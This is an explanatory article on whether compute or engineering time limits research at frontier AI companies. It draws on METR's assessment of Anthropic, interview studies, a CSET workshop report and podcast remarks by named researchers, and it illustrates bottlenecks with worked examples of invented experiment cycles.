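# Compute or engineering time: what frontier AI researchers say limits their work

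## What it means for research to be limited by compute or by engineering time

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, improve those models mostly by experiment. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, tests it, and keeps it if it helps. Each experiment requires compute, which is the processing capacity of AI chips over some period, and engineering time, which is the hours people spend writing, debugging and maintaining the code. Researchers at these companies disagree about which limits their work more.

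The disagreement matters more now that AI systems write much of the companies' code. This should have sped up research a great deal if engineering time was the main limit, but if chips were the main limit, people finish their code sooner and then wait longer for chips to run it.

In November 2026 METR, an AI safety research organisation, published the results of an 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between these figures might mean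 that something other than people's output limits progress, or that people overrate their gain. The figures also have different baselines, since the first compares with last year and the second with having no AI. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli argues from incentives that a company whose researchers had sped up would have good reason to buy them more chips.

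### One experiment, from idea to result

Experiments follow much the same steps everywhere. Owen (2024) worked out these steps in *Automation of AI R&D* from interviews with eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked or had recently worked in large industry laboratories. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a form of attention (the part of a language model that relates each word to the others) that uses less compute would perform as well as the usual one.

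She first has to decide whether the question is worth asking, then which variants to try, what size of model to use, and what result would count as success. Then she writes the code, and the first version rarely works. One of Owen's interviewees expected a fairly complex method to need five rounds of debugging, and estimated that debugging, counted as everything after the first failure, takes about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month implementing variants of this kind of attention.

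When the code works, the job joins the experiment queue, where jobs that are ready to run wait for chips. How long it waits depends on the compute allocation, which is how the company divides its chips among teams and projects. One interviewee kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs to manage this stage. Once the job is running, somebody has to watch it, because machines fail and training can go wrong halfway through. When it finishes, the researcher reads the results and decides whether they answer the question. An odd result may be a discovery or a bug, and finding out which can take another, smaller experiment, which also needs code and a place in the queue.

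Running experiments takes a good deal of labour as well as compute. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories, makes "Run" its own category, with separate entries for monitoring runs and for keeping large clusters of chips working. Owen's interviewees who worked on large experiments found this work a serious challenge, while those on small ones barely mentioned it. AI agents can help with some of this work more than the rest. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone had an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

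A shortage of engineering time can look like a shortage of chips. If a job crashes at midnight and nobody is there to restart it, its chips stay reserved until morning and everyone else waits longer.

### Chips for experiments, for training and for customers

A company with a huge number of chips can still leave its researchers short of them, because research competes with other uses. The company uses training compute for the final run that produces a released model, and serving compute to answer customers' requests. When researchers complain about a shortage of compute, they mean experiment compute, which is what remains for testing ideas.

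*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to final training runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it estimates shares of 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released, so experiments alone took somewhat less than the remaining 77 to 90%. These percentages are shares of spending, not of calculations performed. Experiments get fewer calculations out of each chip than a final run does, because chips sit idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs.

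Serving customers also takes a large share of compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers.

Coding agents save engineering time, but they run on the same chips as other research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on how large that share is at any company, and OpenAI's may still be small if it started near zero.

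### A bottleneck is about the next unit

A bottleneck is the input that would speed up the work most if researchers had a little more of it and the other inputs stayed the same. When asked what limits their work, people often describe how they currently spend their time instead.

Economists measure the effect with an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the other inputs stay the same (formally, ∂ log *Y* / ∂ log *X* for output *Y* and input *X*). If 1% more chips gave 0.4% more research, the elasticity of research with respect to chips would be 0.4.

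Two stages of research can take the same time, yet speeding up one can help more than speeding up the other. In a made-up example, a researcher does one experiment at a time, and each takes ten days: 4 of coding, 4 of waiting for chips and running, and 2 of analysis. An AI tool that made her coding five times faster would shorten the cycle to 6.8 days, while doubling her chips, which would halve the waiting and running, would shorten it to 8. A colleague with larger experiments and simpler code spends 1, 8 and 1 days on the same stages, so the tool would shorten his cycle to 9.2 days and the extra chips would shorten it to 6.

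| Invented cycle (coding / waiting and running / analysis) | Coding five times faster | Chips doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 / 2 days | 6.8 days, 1.47 times as fast | 8 days, 1.25 times as fast |
| 1 / 8 / 1 days | 9.2 days, 1.09 times as fast | 6 days, 1.67 times as fast |

The first researcher should prefer the coding tool and the second the chips. But the tool offers a fivefold improvement and the chips only a twofold one. If the tool only doubled the first researcher's coding speed, her cycle would take 8 days with either one.

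Now suppose that both keep a diary of their working hours. The first works six days in ten, since the chips do the rest, and she codes for four of the six. Coding fills two thirds of her diary and waiting does not appear in it at all, yet a 1% improvement in either would speed her up by the same 0.4%. Her colleague's diary is half coding. For him 1% faster coding is worth 0.1% and 1% more chips 0.8%. (What does track the elasticity, in a cycle as simple as this, is each stage's share of the calendar. Real queues are less obliging, and twice the chips need not halve the wait.)

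The bottleneck also changes once somebody relieves it. After the fivefold gain in coding, the first researcher's cycle takes 6.8 days, and chips account for 4 of them. Doubling her chips would now cut the cycle to 4.8 days, making it 1.42 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times as fast if she had doubled them before the coding gain. She could therefore correctly name coding as her bottleneck one year and chips the next.

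It is hard to infer research speed from the amount of code researchers produce. In a July note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, METR (2026) found two explanations that the amount of code alone cannot distinguish. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending much of the time saved on other bottlenecks because even more code would have been of little use to them. Or coding may have sped up much less, with each extra piece of code being worth a lot.

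### Several experiments at once

The researcher in the example is idle for 4 days out of 10, which few companies would accept for long. Suppose instead that she writes the next experiment while the last one runs. Each experiment still needs 6 days of her work and 4 days on her share of the chips, which has room for only one run at a time.

In 60 days, the researcher has time for 10 experiments and chips for 15, so she finishes 10. Halving the length of each run would not help, because she isn't waiting for runs to finish. If she codes five times faster, each experiment takes only 2.8 days of her work, which gives her time for about 21. She still has chips for only 15, so she finishes 15, and finished code starts to pile up in the queue. Coding even faster would not raise that total, but doubling her chips would raise it to about 21.

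At that point, the number of runs she is allowed limits her work, and the length of each run hardly matters. Suppose a run needs 400 chip-days. It takes four days on 100 chips or two days on 200, but a share that averages 100 chips is enough for 15 runs in 60 days either way.

An experiment's length matters again when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because the researcher cannot write code for a question she does not have yet. How much AI research can be done in parallel is unsettled. Epoch AI says limits on parallel work could slow or prevent an acceleration driven by automated researchers, depending on how strong those limits are.

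### Three questions that sound alike

In interviews and surveys, researchers answer questions about what takes up their day, what they would ask for more of, and what limits the whole company's progress. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Asking researchers how they spend their day highlights coding and debugging, which all of Owen's interviewees called important and time-consuming. The answers are a good guide to which chores people would like to hand over, but a poor one to how much doing so would help research. One interviewee warned that the effect might be much larger or much smaller than the hours suggest.

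What a researcher would ask for depends on what she already has. Giving her team more chips may mean taking them from another team, so even a sensible request may not advance the company's research overall. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers are only weak evidence that staff value a percent of compute slightly more than a percent of headcount, because both trades were hypothetical.

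Individual employees can't easily see what limits the company as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have companies assign staff and chips to teams at random and compare the results, but they recognise that this is expensive. The cheapest substitute they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice of both. The answers would at least estimate the benefit of adding more of each. They would also provide evidence on whether people and chips are complements, so that more of one helps little without the other, or substitutes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ties this distinction to whether progress requires near-frontier experiments, which are tests that use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest current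 training run.

Researchers' answers also depend on the size of the change they are asked to imagine. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies who think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. The interviews pointed to compute for experiments as the likely bottleneck. This was nearly inevitable, because with that much labour, coding and analysis in the cycle of 4, 4 and 2 days would take minutes, while waiting and running would still take four days. Someone who is very short of coding time today could honestly give the same answer.

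### Research taste

Faster code and more chips help a researcher test ideas, but not choose which ones to test. Research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying, may limit progress more than either compute or engineering time. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, though these take little dedicated time. One said that if the topic is uninteresting, the rest of the project will be too.

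Research taste, the ability to choose ideas that are likely to work, affects how many ten-day cycles a success takes rather than the length of each one. If one idea in ten works, a success takes an average of 100 days. A researcher who chooses well enough that one idea in five works needs only 50. That doubles her pace without new chips or faster code, a larger gain than either gave the first researcher in the table.

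People disagree about whether AI systems have any taste. For this reason, Epoch AI divided the tasks that call for taste, such as deciding to scale up a recipe for post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour and skills), more finely than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as a reason human labour could remain a bottleneck even with capable agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

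Poor taste also increases the need for chips, since researchers who choose experiments badly have to run more of them. In another July note, METR (2026) set agents to speed up the training of a small language model and gave them continuous access to four machines with high-end chips. The agents ran many experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR attributes this to its own set-up, which it thinks was inefficient, so the figure doesn't measure the agents' judgment. Still, a laboratory that tests whatever it can think of will run out of chips sooner than one that chooses well, and its researchers will truthfully report that they need more compute.

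## Interview studies with laboratory researchers

Three sets of interviews, dated from 2024 to September 2025, cover 38 AI researchers. By the interviewers' counts, 19 were current or former staff of large AI companies. The interviewees were anonymous, so the same person could appear twice. The interviewers asked what researchers do all day, what would happen at a company with almost unlimited labour, and whether AI could come to improve itself. None asked whether compute or engineering time limited people's work more, but some researchers mentioned chips and code in the interviews.

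### Where the working day goes

Owen interviewed eight researchers for an hour each, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute. Three had recent experience at large industry laboratories, two came from open-source projects, two were graduate students and one worked at a start-up. Four had helped to develop large language models, three on training and one on evaluation. The interviews therefore describe AI research in general rather than work at large companies alone.

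Owen spent 10 to 20 minutes on each participant's typical day and about as long on what AI might automate within five years. Most of the remaining time went to how to test whether an AI agent can do research work. The questions were all about the participants' own hours and none were about waiting, so a researcher with jobs stuck in a queue would have had to bring that up herself.

All eight participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. To find out how much of this work an agent might take over, Owen described two tasks to them. One was to implement a more efficient form of attention in an existing model and test the result, and the other was to find an error in code that runs on the chips. Five participants expected research to speed up significantly if an agent could carry out well-defined experiments like the attention task, and six expected the same of an agent that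 could debug. One thought the experiment-running agent would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Both could be right about their own jobs. The sceptic considered the attention task simple, and said the bugs worth handing over are those where the code runs without errors but the results are mathematically wrong. Several others also distinguished explicit errors from silent ones, though three thought help with the easy bugs would already matter.

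Some participants doubted that coding only takes time away from research. Two noted that a researcher may need to understand an experiment in detail to interpret its results. One of them added that when an idea is new, writing the code yourself and noticing every decision involved is part of the research. If so, having an agent write the code saves less time than the coding would have taken, because the researcher still has to learn what the agent wrote. Four participants also worried about reliability, since someone has to check an unreliable agent's work. Six stressed communication with colleagues, which is neither coding nor waiting for chips. One of these six had to catch up on questions that were delaying current projects.

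Three participants mentioned compute as an obstacle, but they meant the chips that AI agents would need, especially agents that launch their own experiments, rather than a shortage of chips for the participants' current experiments. Even a laboratory with capable agents might prefer to use its spare compute for experiments and larger models. This claim is about a competing use of chips that was still in the future in 2024. It suggests indirectly that these participants thought compute for experiments was scarce, because a laboratory with plenty of chips would hardly need to worry about how many its agents used. Owen does not report whether any of the three worked at a large company.

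The participants' forecasts show how much the field has changed since 2024. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a description in plain language. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks, and two expected help with little beyond routine software work. One of these last two called a 20 to 50% productivity gain from an assistant "pretty optimistic" and, with GPT-4 in mind, described current models' reasoning as too shallow for the hardest programming. AI now writes much of the companies' code, so the hours that Owen's participants described are best read as a rough baseline from before that change. Owen called the estimates approximate and speculative, and suggested that a later study measure how researchers use their time, for instance by recording their screens.

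### A company with 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers spoke to five current or former staff of leading AI companies, who talked mostly about compute, whereas Owen's participants talked mostly about code. The interviewers posed a thought experiment in which 30 fast-thinking AI copies replace each employee. In it, the supply of chips for experiments and training keeps growing at the rate of recent years, and the copies run on additional chips. This setup shaped the answers, because it ruled out the competition for chips between agents and experiments that had worried three of Owen's participants.

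Each interviewee picked a large project of their own that had taken at least a month, estimated how long it would have taken with the copies, and said what would have kept it from going faster still. They then estimated how soon the copies would deliver the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 and 30 years. For anyone who named compute as the bottleneck, the interviewer had a list to read out of ways around the shortage, such as bug-free experiments, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and a better division of chips and staff among teams.

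Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One listed things the copies could improve, such as the model's architecture, the selection of training data and numerical precision, but added that testing any of them would still take compute. Another said that experimentation was already short of compute, with a backlog of tasks to run, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Because that remark is about 2024 rather than an imagined company, it is the most direct evidence in these interviews that compute was the bottleneck at the time, though it comes from one person at one unnamed company.

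The individual estimates vary widely. The implied pace in the table is the amount of ordinary progress divided by the time that progress would take with the copies.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Progress with the copies | Implied pace | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 times; 2 to 2.5; 3 | 30% faster | 15% faster |
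| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' in 18 months | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' in 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10 times; 2.5 to 3.3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 times; 5 to 10 | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster |

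Forethought summarises these answers as progress at 2 to 20 times the usual pace. Researcher 1's estimate for three years' progress, 1.5 times, falls below that range. The figure of 20 comes from Researcher 3, and nobody else went above 10. Researchers 2 and 3 also gave figures for periods that were not in the script, 5 and 60 years. The three answers about ten years' progress range from 2 to 10 times.

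Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article about AI systems that design their successors, has since reported that the pace of progress could jump by a factor of 2 to 20, according to research based on interviews. That range comes from guesses that five people made in the spring of 2024 about a company with 900 times its actual labour, and they stressed how uncertain they were. A reader could easily mistake it for a forecast about today's AI agents.

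The five also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger multiple over ten years than over three, while Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 to about 3. Interviewees gave arguments for both views, but the published account doesn't link the arguments to particular estimates. One interviewee thought the copies would use up the readily available advances, after which better algorithms would bring diminishing returns unless compute also grew. Another expected a new paradigm within 3 to 10 years, comparable to the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models). That would favour exploratory work, which abundant labour would speed up considerably.

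The estimates for past projects give some indirect evidence about engineering time in 2024. With 900 times the labour, coding and analysis take almost no time, leaving only the part of a project that labour could not speed up. If the experiments ran exactly as before, a project that went 1.5 times as fast must have originally spent two thirds of its time running them, and a project that went ten times as fast only a tenth. On that reading, Researcher 4 was describing work in which nine tenths of the time went to something other than running experiments, and could still truthfully say that compute would be the limit once the copies arrived.

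That reading is too simple, because the copies would also run fewer and better experiments. Researcher 4 thought that better design alone might make the experiments finish up to five times as fast. At five times the speed, the experiments would have taken half of the original project, not a tenth. The high estimates are therefore compatible with almost any division between chips and labour in 2024. Researcher 1's low estimate is more informative. If "50% faster" means 1.5 times the speed and not half the time, the estimate implies, however it is adjusted, that the project spent most of its time on experiments that extra labour could not speed up.

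The last two columns of the table refer only to the experimental part of a project, and their product is not an estimate of the total gain. Researcher 3 expected at least a twofold gain from bug-free code, at least another twofold gain from better design, a tenfold gain from smaller experiments, and at least a tenfold gain for the whole project from a better division of resources. The low ends of these estimates multiply to 400, but the researcher estimated a 20-fold gain in overall progress. The gains presumably overlap a good deal.

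Estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments range from 5% to fivefold, and part of that gap may come from different meanings of "bug". Some interviewees pointed out that the word can cover more than coding errors. In a broad sense, it also covers cases where a researcher misunderstands a question and sees that it was misguided only after building an experiment and reading the results. One interviewee expected a significant gain from avoiding bugs of this kind. But they are failures of research taste that use up both coding time and compute, and faster programming would not prevent them.

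### Ways around a shortage of chips

Most of Forethought's interviewees accepted that compute would be the limit, but they disagreed about how much more research the copies could get out of the same chips.

One researcher argued that many people are already good at choosing which experiments to run, and that nobody can become much better because results are noisy and give only limited guidance about what to try next. Those who expected more pointed out that AI systems could read the entire research literature and share ideas across the whole research community, which no human can do. One suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest, and that AI systems might pick more of the valuable ones. If so, a laboratory could make much faster progress without more chips.

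Running more small experiments can save compute, and coding time usually limits them more than chips do, but their results may not hold for large models. An interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models might have dropped one of the most useful methods in the field. Researcher 3 nevertheless expected a tenfold gain from running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible, while Researcher 1 expected only 5%.

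The researchers disagreed most about how much they would gain from dividing chips and staff better among teams. Researcher 3 thought this could speed up a whole project by 10 to 100 times, Researcher 5 said 5%, and Researcher 4 said it "doesn't matter very much". One argument for a small gain was that companies already optimise their use of chips heavily, especially for large experiments. An interviewee who expected a large gain had the organisation in mind more than the chips, because parts of a company do work of questionable value and information gets stuck with executives. But this interviewee also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that go ahead regardless.

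Some kinds of work need little compute. One interviewee mentioned better prompts and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. The same person thought fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) was limited more by talent than by compute. Another proposed having most of the copies write training data, which would turn labour into better models without many experiments.

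One interviewee questioned the premise that compute would grow only at its usual rate, arguing that a company with that much labour would use some of it to earn money for more compute. This is a problem for the conclusion that compute would be the limit, because the interviewers had fixed its growth in advance. They acknowledge this problem and the small size of their sample. They drew the sample from their own professional contacts and think it best represents researchers who expect fast progress.

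### Limits on AI that improves itself

The largest of the three studies, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), is the least related to daily research work. Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more powerful version of itself, that version designs the next, and so on. The 25 were among 182 people invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies at the time and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

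The script had 14 main questions. Most were about how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems and what governments should do about the risks. None of the questions mentioned compute, but it came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, and data came up in 5.

The 11 participants who raised compute had different concerns, so they should not all be counted as reporting a shortage of compute for experiments. Some regarded limits on compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more. Others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth later. There was also concern that the need for compute would concentrate the market among a few companies. A professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work described it as a huge search through possible training settings, given "the proper amount of compute", which treats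 compute as essential but does not imply that the professor had ever run short of it.

The published results also don't show which participants raised compute. The study compares company and academic researchers on other matters, such as how clear they find the path to automated research and how much it worries them, but not on compute. It came up in 11 interviews, and 11 participants had worked at frontier companies, but the two groups could overlap completely, partly or not at all.

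The most direct statement about current limits came from a researcher at a frontier company, who in 2025 called human time "a very key constraint" on progress. The researcher argued that models need to become able to judge their own answers, and that human time will stop holding back progress once they can. Human time is broader than engineering time because it includes judging results and deciding what to do next, and this argument is specifically about judgment. Still, the researcher named human time before compute when describing what limited progress.

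Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having ideas harder. Two of them said the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, because AI systems can already produce ideas in large quantities. A doctoral student said this may be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and models tend to pick up what is typical in their data. This is a problem for a laboratory that is short of chips, because more untested ideas mean a longer wait to run experiments.

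Participants disagreed about whether present methods would get that far. According to Field, 12 of the 21 who addressed the question clearly expected current scaling trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Scaling includes larger training runs, so these 12 were counting on a growing supply of chips, whether or not they named compute as a limit. At some point, 16 of the 25 participants expressed doubt that improvements would lead to further improvements.

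The interviews have quickly become dated. In August 2026, Field listed milestones that participants had proposed and that AI systems had since reached or approached. One example is a set-up built by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, in which an agent changes some code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Once it works, such a loop needs little engineering time and can use as many chips as its owner will provide. If laboratories now do much of their research this way, the company researcher's remark about human time may no longer hold.

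### A workshop with company staff

Employees of frontier companies also attended a closed workshop in July 2025, along with academics, government officials and people from civil society. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted the day-and-a-half event. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion but includes no statement by company staff on whether compute or engineering time limited them more. It lists compute as a possible bottleneck, along with tasks that AI cannot automate and data that companies would have to collect in the outside world. But it describes a future constraint, in which developers' access to compute may later limit how far they can automate their research.

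Participants reported that AI saved them time. A successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error), far more than he could have made by himself.

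The second anecdote shows how saving engineers time can increase the demand for compute. A training environment is useful only once a model trains on it, and training on a thousand environments takes more compute than training on a dozen. In the published account, the employee did not say where that compute would come from, so it is an inference that his anecdote points to a shortage. The researcher's half-hour tasks were "well-chosen", and nobody reported how much of his work consisted of such tasks.

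Participants with strong views were split between expecting rapid progress and expecting an early plateau. They disagreed partly about whether bottlenecks last. Some relied on Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that if only one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts soon determine the speed of the whole. The invented researcher whose ten-day cycle never falls below four days is an example. Others thought that faster progress would remove each bottleneck in turn. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because observers can interpret the same thing as either a bottleneck or a source of future growth. A long experiment queue, for example, may mean that research has reached the limit of its chips, or that progress will jump once someone finds a way to run experiments with less compute.

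The workshop report also offers less independent support than its date suggests, because its description of what AI research consists of relies partly on Owen's six categories of work, which are based on eight interviews from 2024.

### Why coding and compute both come out on top

Researchers across the studies largely agree that AI will take over writing and debugging experiments before it takes over choosing them. All eight of Owen's participants thought so, as did many of Field's. Researchers also widely agree that choosing experiments well is worth a lot, though one of Forethought's interviewees thought many people already choose well.

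The studies seem to contradict each other on compute and engineering time, but much of the contradiction comes from differences in the questions. The previous section described two invented researchers, one with 4 days of coding in her ten-day cycle and one with a single day in his. Both would tell Owen that coding takes up much of their working time, and both would tell Forethought's interviewers that compute is the limit, without changing their minds between the two interviews.

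Cunningham and colleagues would ask managers about having twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both, and that question does distinguish between these two people. Suppose doubling the researchers halves the days of coding and analysis, and doubling the chips halves the days of waiting and running.

| Invented cycle (coding / waiting and running / analysis) | Working time spent coding | 900 times the labour | Twice the researchers | Twice the chips | Twice both |
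|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 / 2 days | 67% | About 4 days | 7 days | 8 days | 5 days |
| 1 / 8 / 1 days | 50% | About 8 days | 9 days | 6 days | 5 days |

She would do slightly better with a colleague than with more chips, while he would do much better with the chips. Real colleagues help less than this. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that adding engineers can slow a project because they end up reviewing one another's code. None of the three studies asked about doubling either input, so the 38 interviews don't show how many interviewees would gain slightly more from a colleague, as she would, and how many would gain much more from chips, as he would.

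## What named researchers have said in podcasts, talks and posts

Several researchers have discussed these limits under their own names, mostly in long podcast interviews. Transcripts let anyone read the question before each answer, which is an advantage over studies of anonymous staff. The interviews discussed here date from March 2024 to November 2025, before and during the spread of coding agents, so they are weaker evidence about research in 2026.

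### Ten times the compute for Gemini

In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 28 March, host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two researchers. Douglas was then working on the Gemini models at Google, mainly on inference, which means running finished models quickly and cheaply. He had also done some work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Bricken studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic.

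On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Douglas how much more effective a researcher he would be with ten times as many chips. Douglas replied that the Gemini programme would probably be "maybe five times faster". His estimate therefore concerns what limits the company's progress, not what limited his own daily work. It was an offhand guess, and he gave no calculation.

Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, presumably because five is half of ten. Under the definition in the opening section, a constant elasticity would be about 0.7, since 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. Doubling the chips would then make Gemini's research about 1.6 times as fast.

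Douglas's estimate can also be compared with the invented ten-day cycle, in which extra chips shorten only the waiting and running. Ten times the chips would make that cycle five times as fast only if waiting and running took almost nine of the ten days. The invented colleague whose experiments spend eight days waiting and running would go only about 3.6 times as fast. So if Gemini's experiments follow one another, Douglas was describing a programme in which chips mattered more than in either invented example. If Gemini's teams run many experiments at once, his answer could also mean that chips were the only limit until the programme went five times as fast, and that people would then become the limit.

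Douglas said that most laboratories were "somewhat compute bound", because there are always more experiments to run. He compared this with biology, where researchers have to grow cells before they can learn anything. By this standard, almost every laboratory will always be short of compute. The fivefold estimate is more useful because it is about how much progress the extra experiments would bring.

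Douglas thought engineering work limited Gemini less than compute and research taste did. He estimated that Google had 180,000 to 200,000 employees, many of them excellent software engineers, and argued that if engineering were the main limit, Google should have been able to speed Gemini up by moving more of them onto it. He had thought a lot about how to do this and called it a very complex organisational problem.

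But this shows only that adding people is hard. Tools that make existing engineers faster don't add colleagues to coordinate with, and Douglas expected such tools to speed up both his own work and progress in general. He added that compute would also have to grow for AI to meaningfully speed up the search for better algorithms, which implies that chips and engineering time are complements.

### Shared code, taste and speed

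Douglas described research on Gemini as a cycle of having an idea, testing it at several scales and working out what went wrong. He thought the hard part was choosing among ideas with poor information, rather than writing large amounts of code or coming up with ideas, since many people already had long lists they wanted to try. A lab can train a series of small models, plot performance against compute, and extend the curve to estimate how a much larger model will do. According to Douglas, the curve holds only for some changes, and a change that helps small models can hurt large ones, so researchers have to guess which changes will still help at larger scales.

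Douglas described software engineering as a smaller obstacle. A code base shared by many researchers has to be large and capable, which makes it complex, and Douglas said somebody working alone can try ideas much faster. His example was Alec Radford, who did much of the pioneering work at OpenAI. Douglas had heard that Radford worked mostly in a Jupyter notebook, a simple tool for writing and running code in small pieces, while somebody else turned his code into a production version. A large team therefore spends some of its engineering time on complexity that comes from its size, and hiring more engineers could increase that time.

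Douglas also said that the best researchers he had seen could all try experiments extremely fast, and that at smaller scales "cycle time separates people". He was comparing researchers with each other, so this is consistent with his view that compute limits Gemini more than engineering does. If the researchers on a team have similar access to chips, the differences between their results must come from other things, such as how fast they work or how well they choose experiments. Giving everyone more chips could still speed up the programme more than making everyone as quick as its best researchers.

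Bricken objected that Douglas's answer was true only of the Gemini team. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, he thought a shortage of engineers was a big bottleneck, and his team wanted to keep hiring them. The team had many more ideas than it could test. It needed the skill to run an experiment quickly, read the result and try the next thing, and the discipline to drop less important ideas. "The faster I can do my engineering, the more experiments I can run," he said.

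Anthropic made the same claim in a post recruiting engineers, where it called engineering one of the major bottlenecks to progress in interpretability. One of its two examples was a "distributed shuffle", which means putting training data into random order when the data is too large for one machine. Anthropic had an incentive to stress its need for engineers in such a post. Bricken's description of his own week-to-week work is better evidence, though he was hiring too.

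Chips worried Bricken less than they worried Douglas, perhaps because interpretability researchers mostly study models that already exist. Bricken named engineers as the limit only on his own team, and within about ten minutes of the same interview he also named chips as a limit on the field. When Douglas agreed that models improve through many small discoveries rather than one sudden breakthrough, Bricken added that this was especially true "while we're still hardware constrained".

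### Too few people at Anthropic

Douglas and Bricken returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, released on 22 May 2025. Douglas had since moved to Anthropic, where he worked on scaling up reinforcement learning, and Bricken still worked on interpretability. This time both talked more about a shortage of people.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted that AI systems would soon be good at computer use, which means operating ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Douglas replied that outsiders overestimate how well AI laboratories run. He said every part of making a model was a best effort under great time pressure, at companies "trying desperately to pull and upskill enough people". He said it made sense to put the next available person on coding, because it was more valuable than computer use and easier to make progress on. When Patel pressed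 him about an agent that could do his taxes, including searching his email for receipts, Douglas said one person-month of effort would solve that kind of problem.

Bricken agreed that there was a lot of easy work and "just not enough people" to do it. He had five projects that he wanted researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme for outsiders to work on, but he was mentoring only one. His team had grown sixfold since he joined and still could not explore everything that seemed obviously worthwhile. He thought Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was making everyone more productive, though he sounded unsure how much difference this made.

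Faster coding might not have helped the four projects that went without a mentor, because a mentor has to explain the question, follow the work and judge the results, and a coding agent saves little of that time. Bricken expected this kind of supervision to become a larger part of the job. He predicted that researchers would soon launch a hundred agents at once, and that the bottleneck would then be people's ability to check their answers. To ease this, he suggested automated tests or having agents summarise one another's findings. He also mentioned a more mundane obstacle, that many of the tools agents needed were not yet connected to one another.

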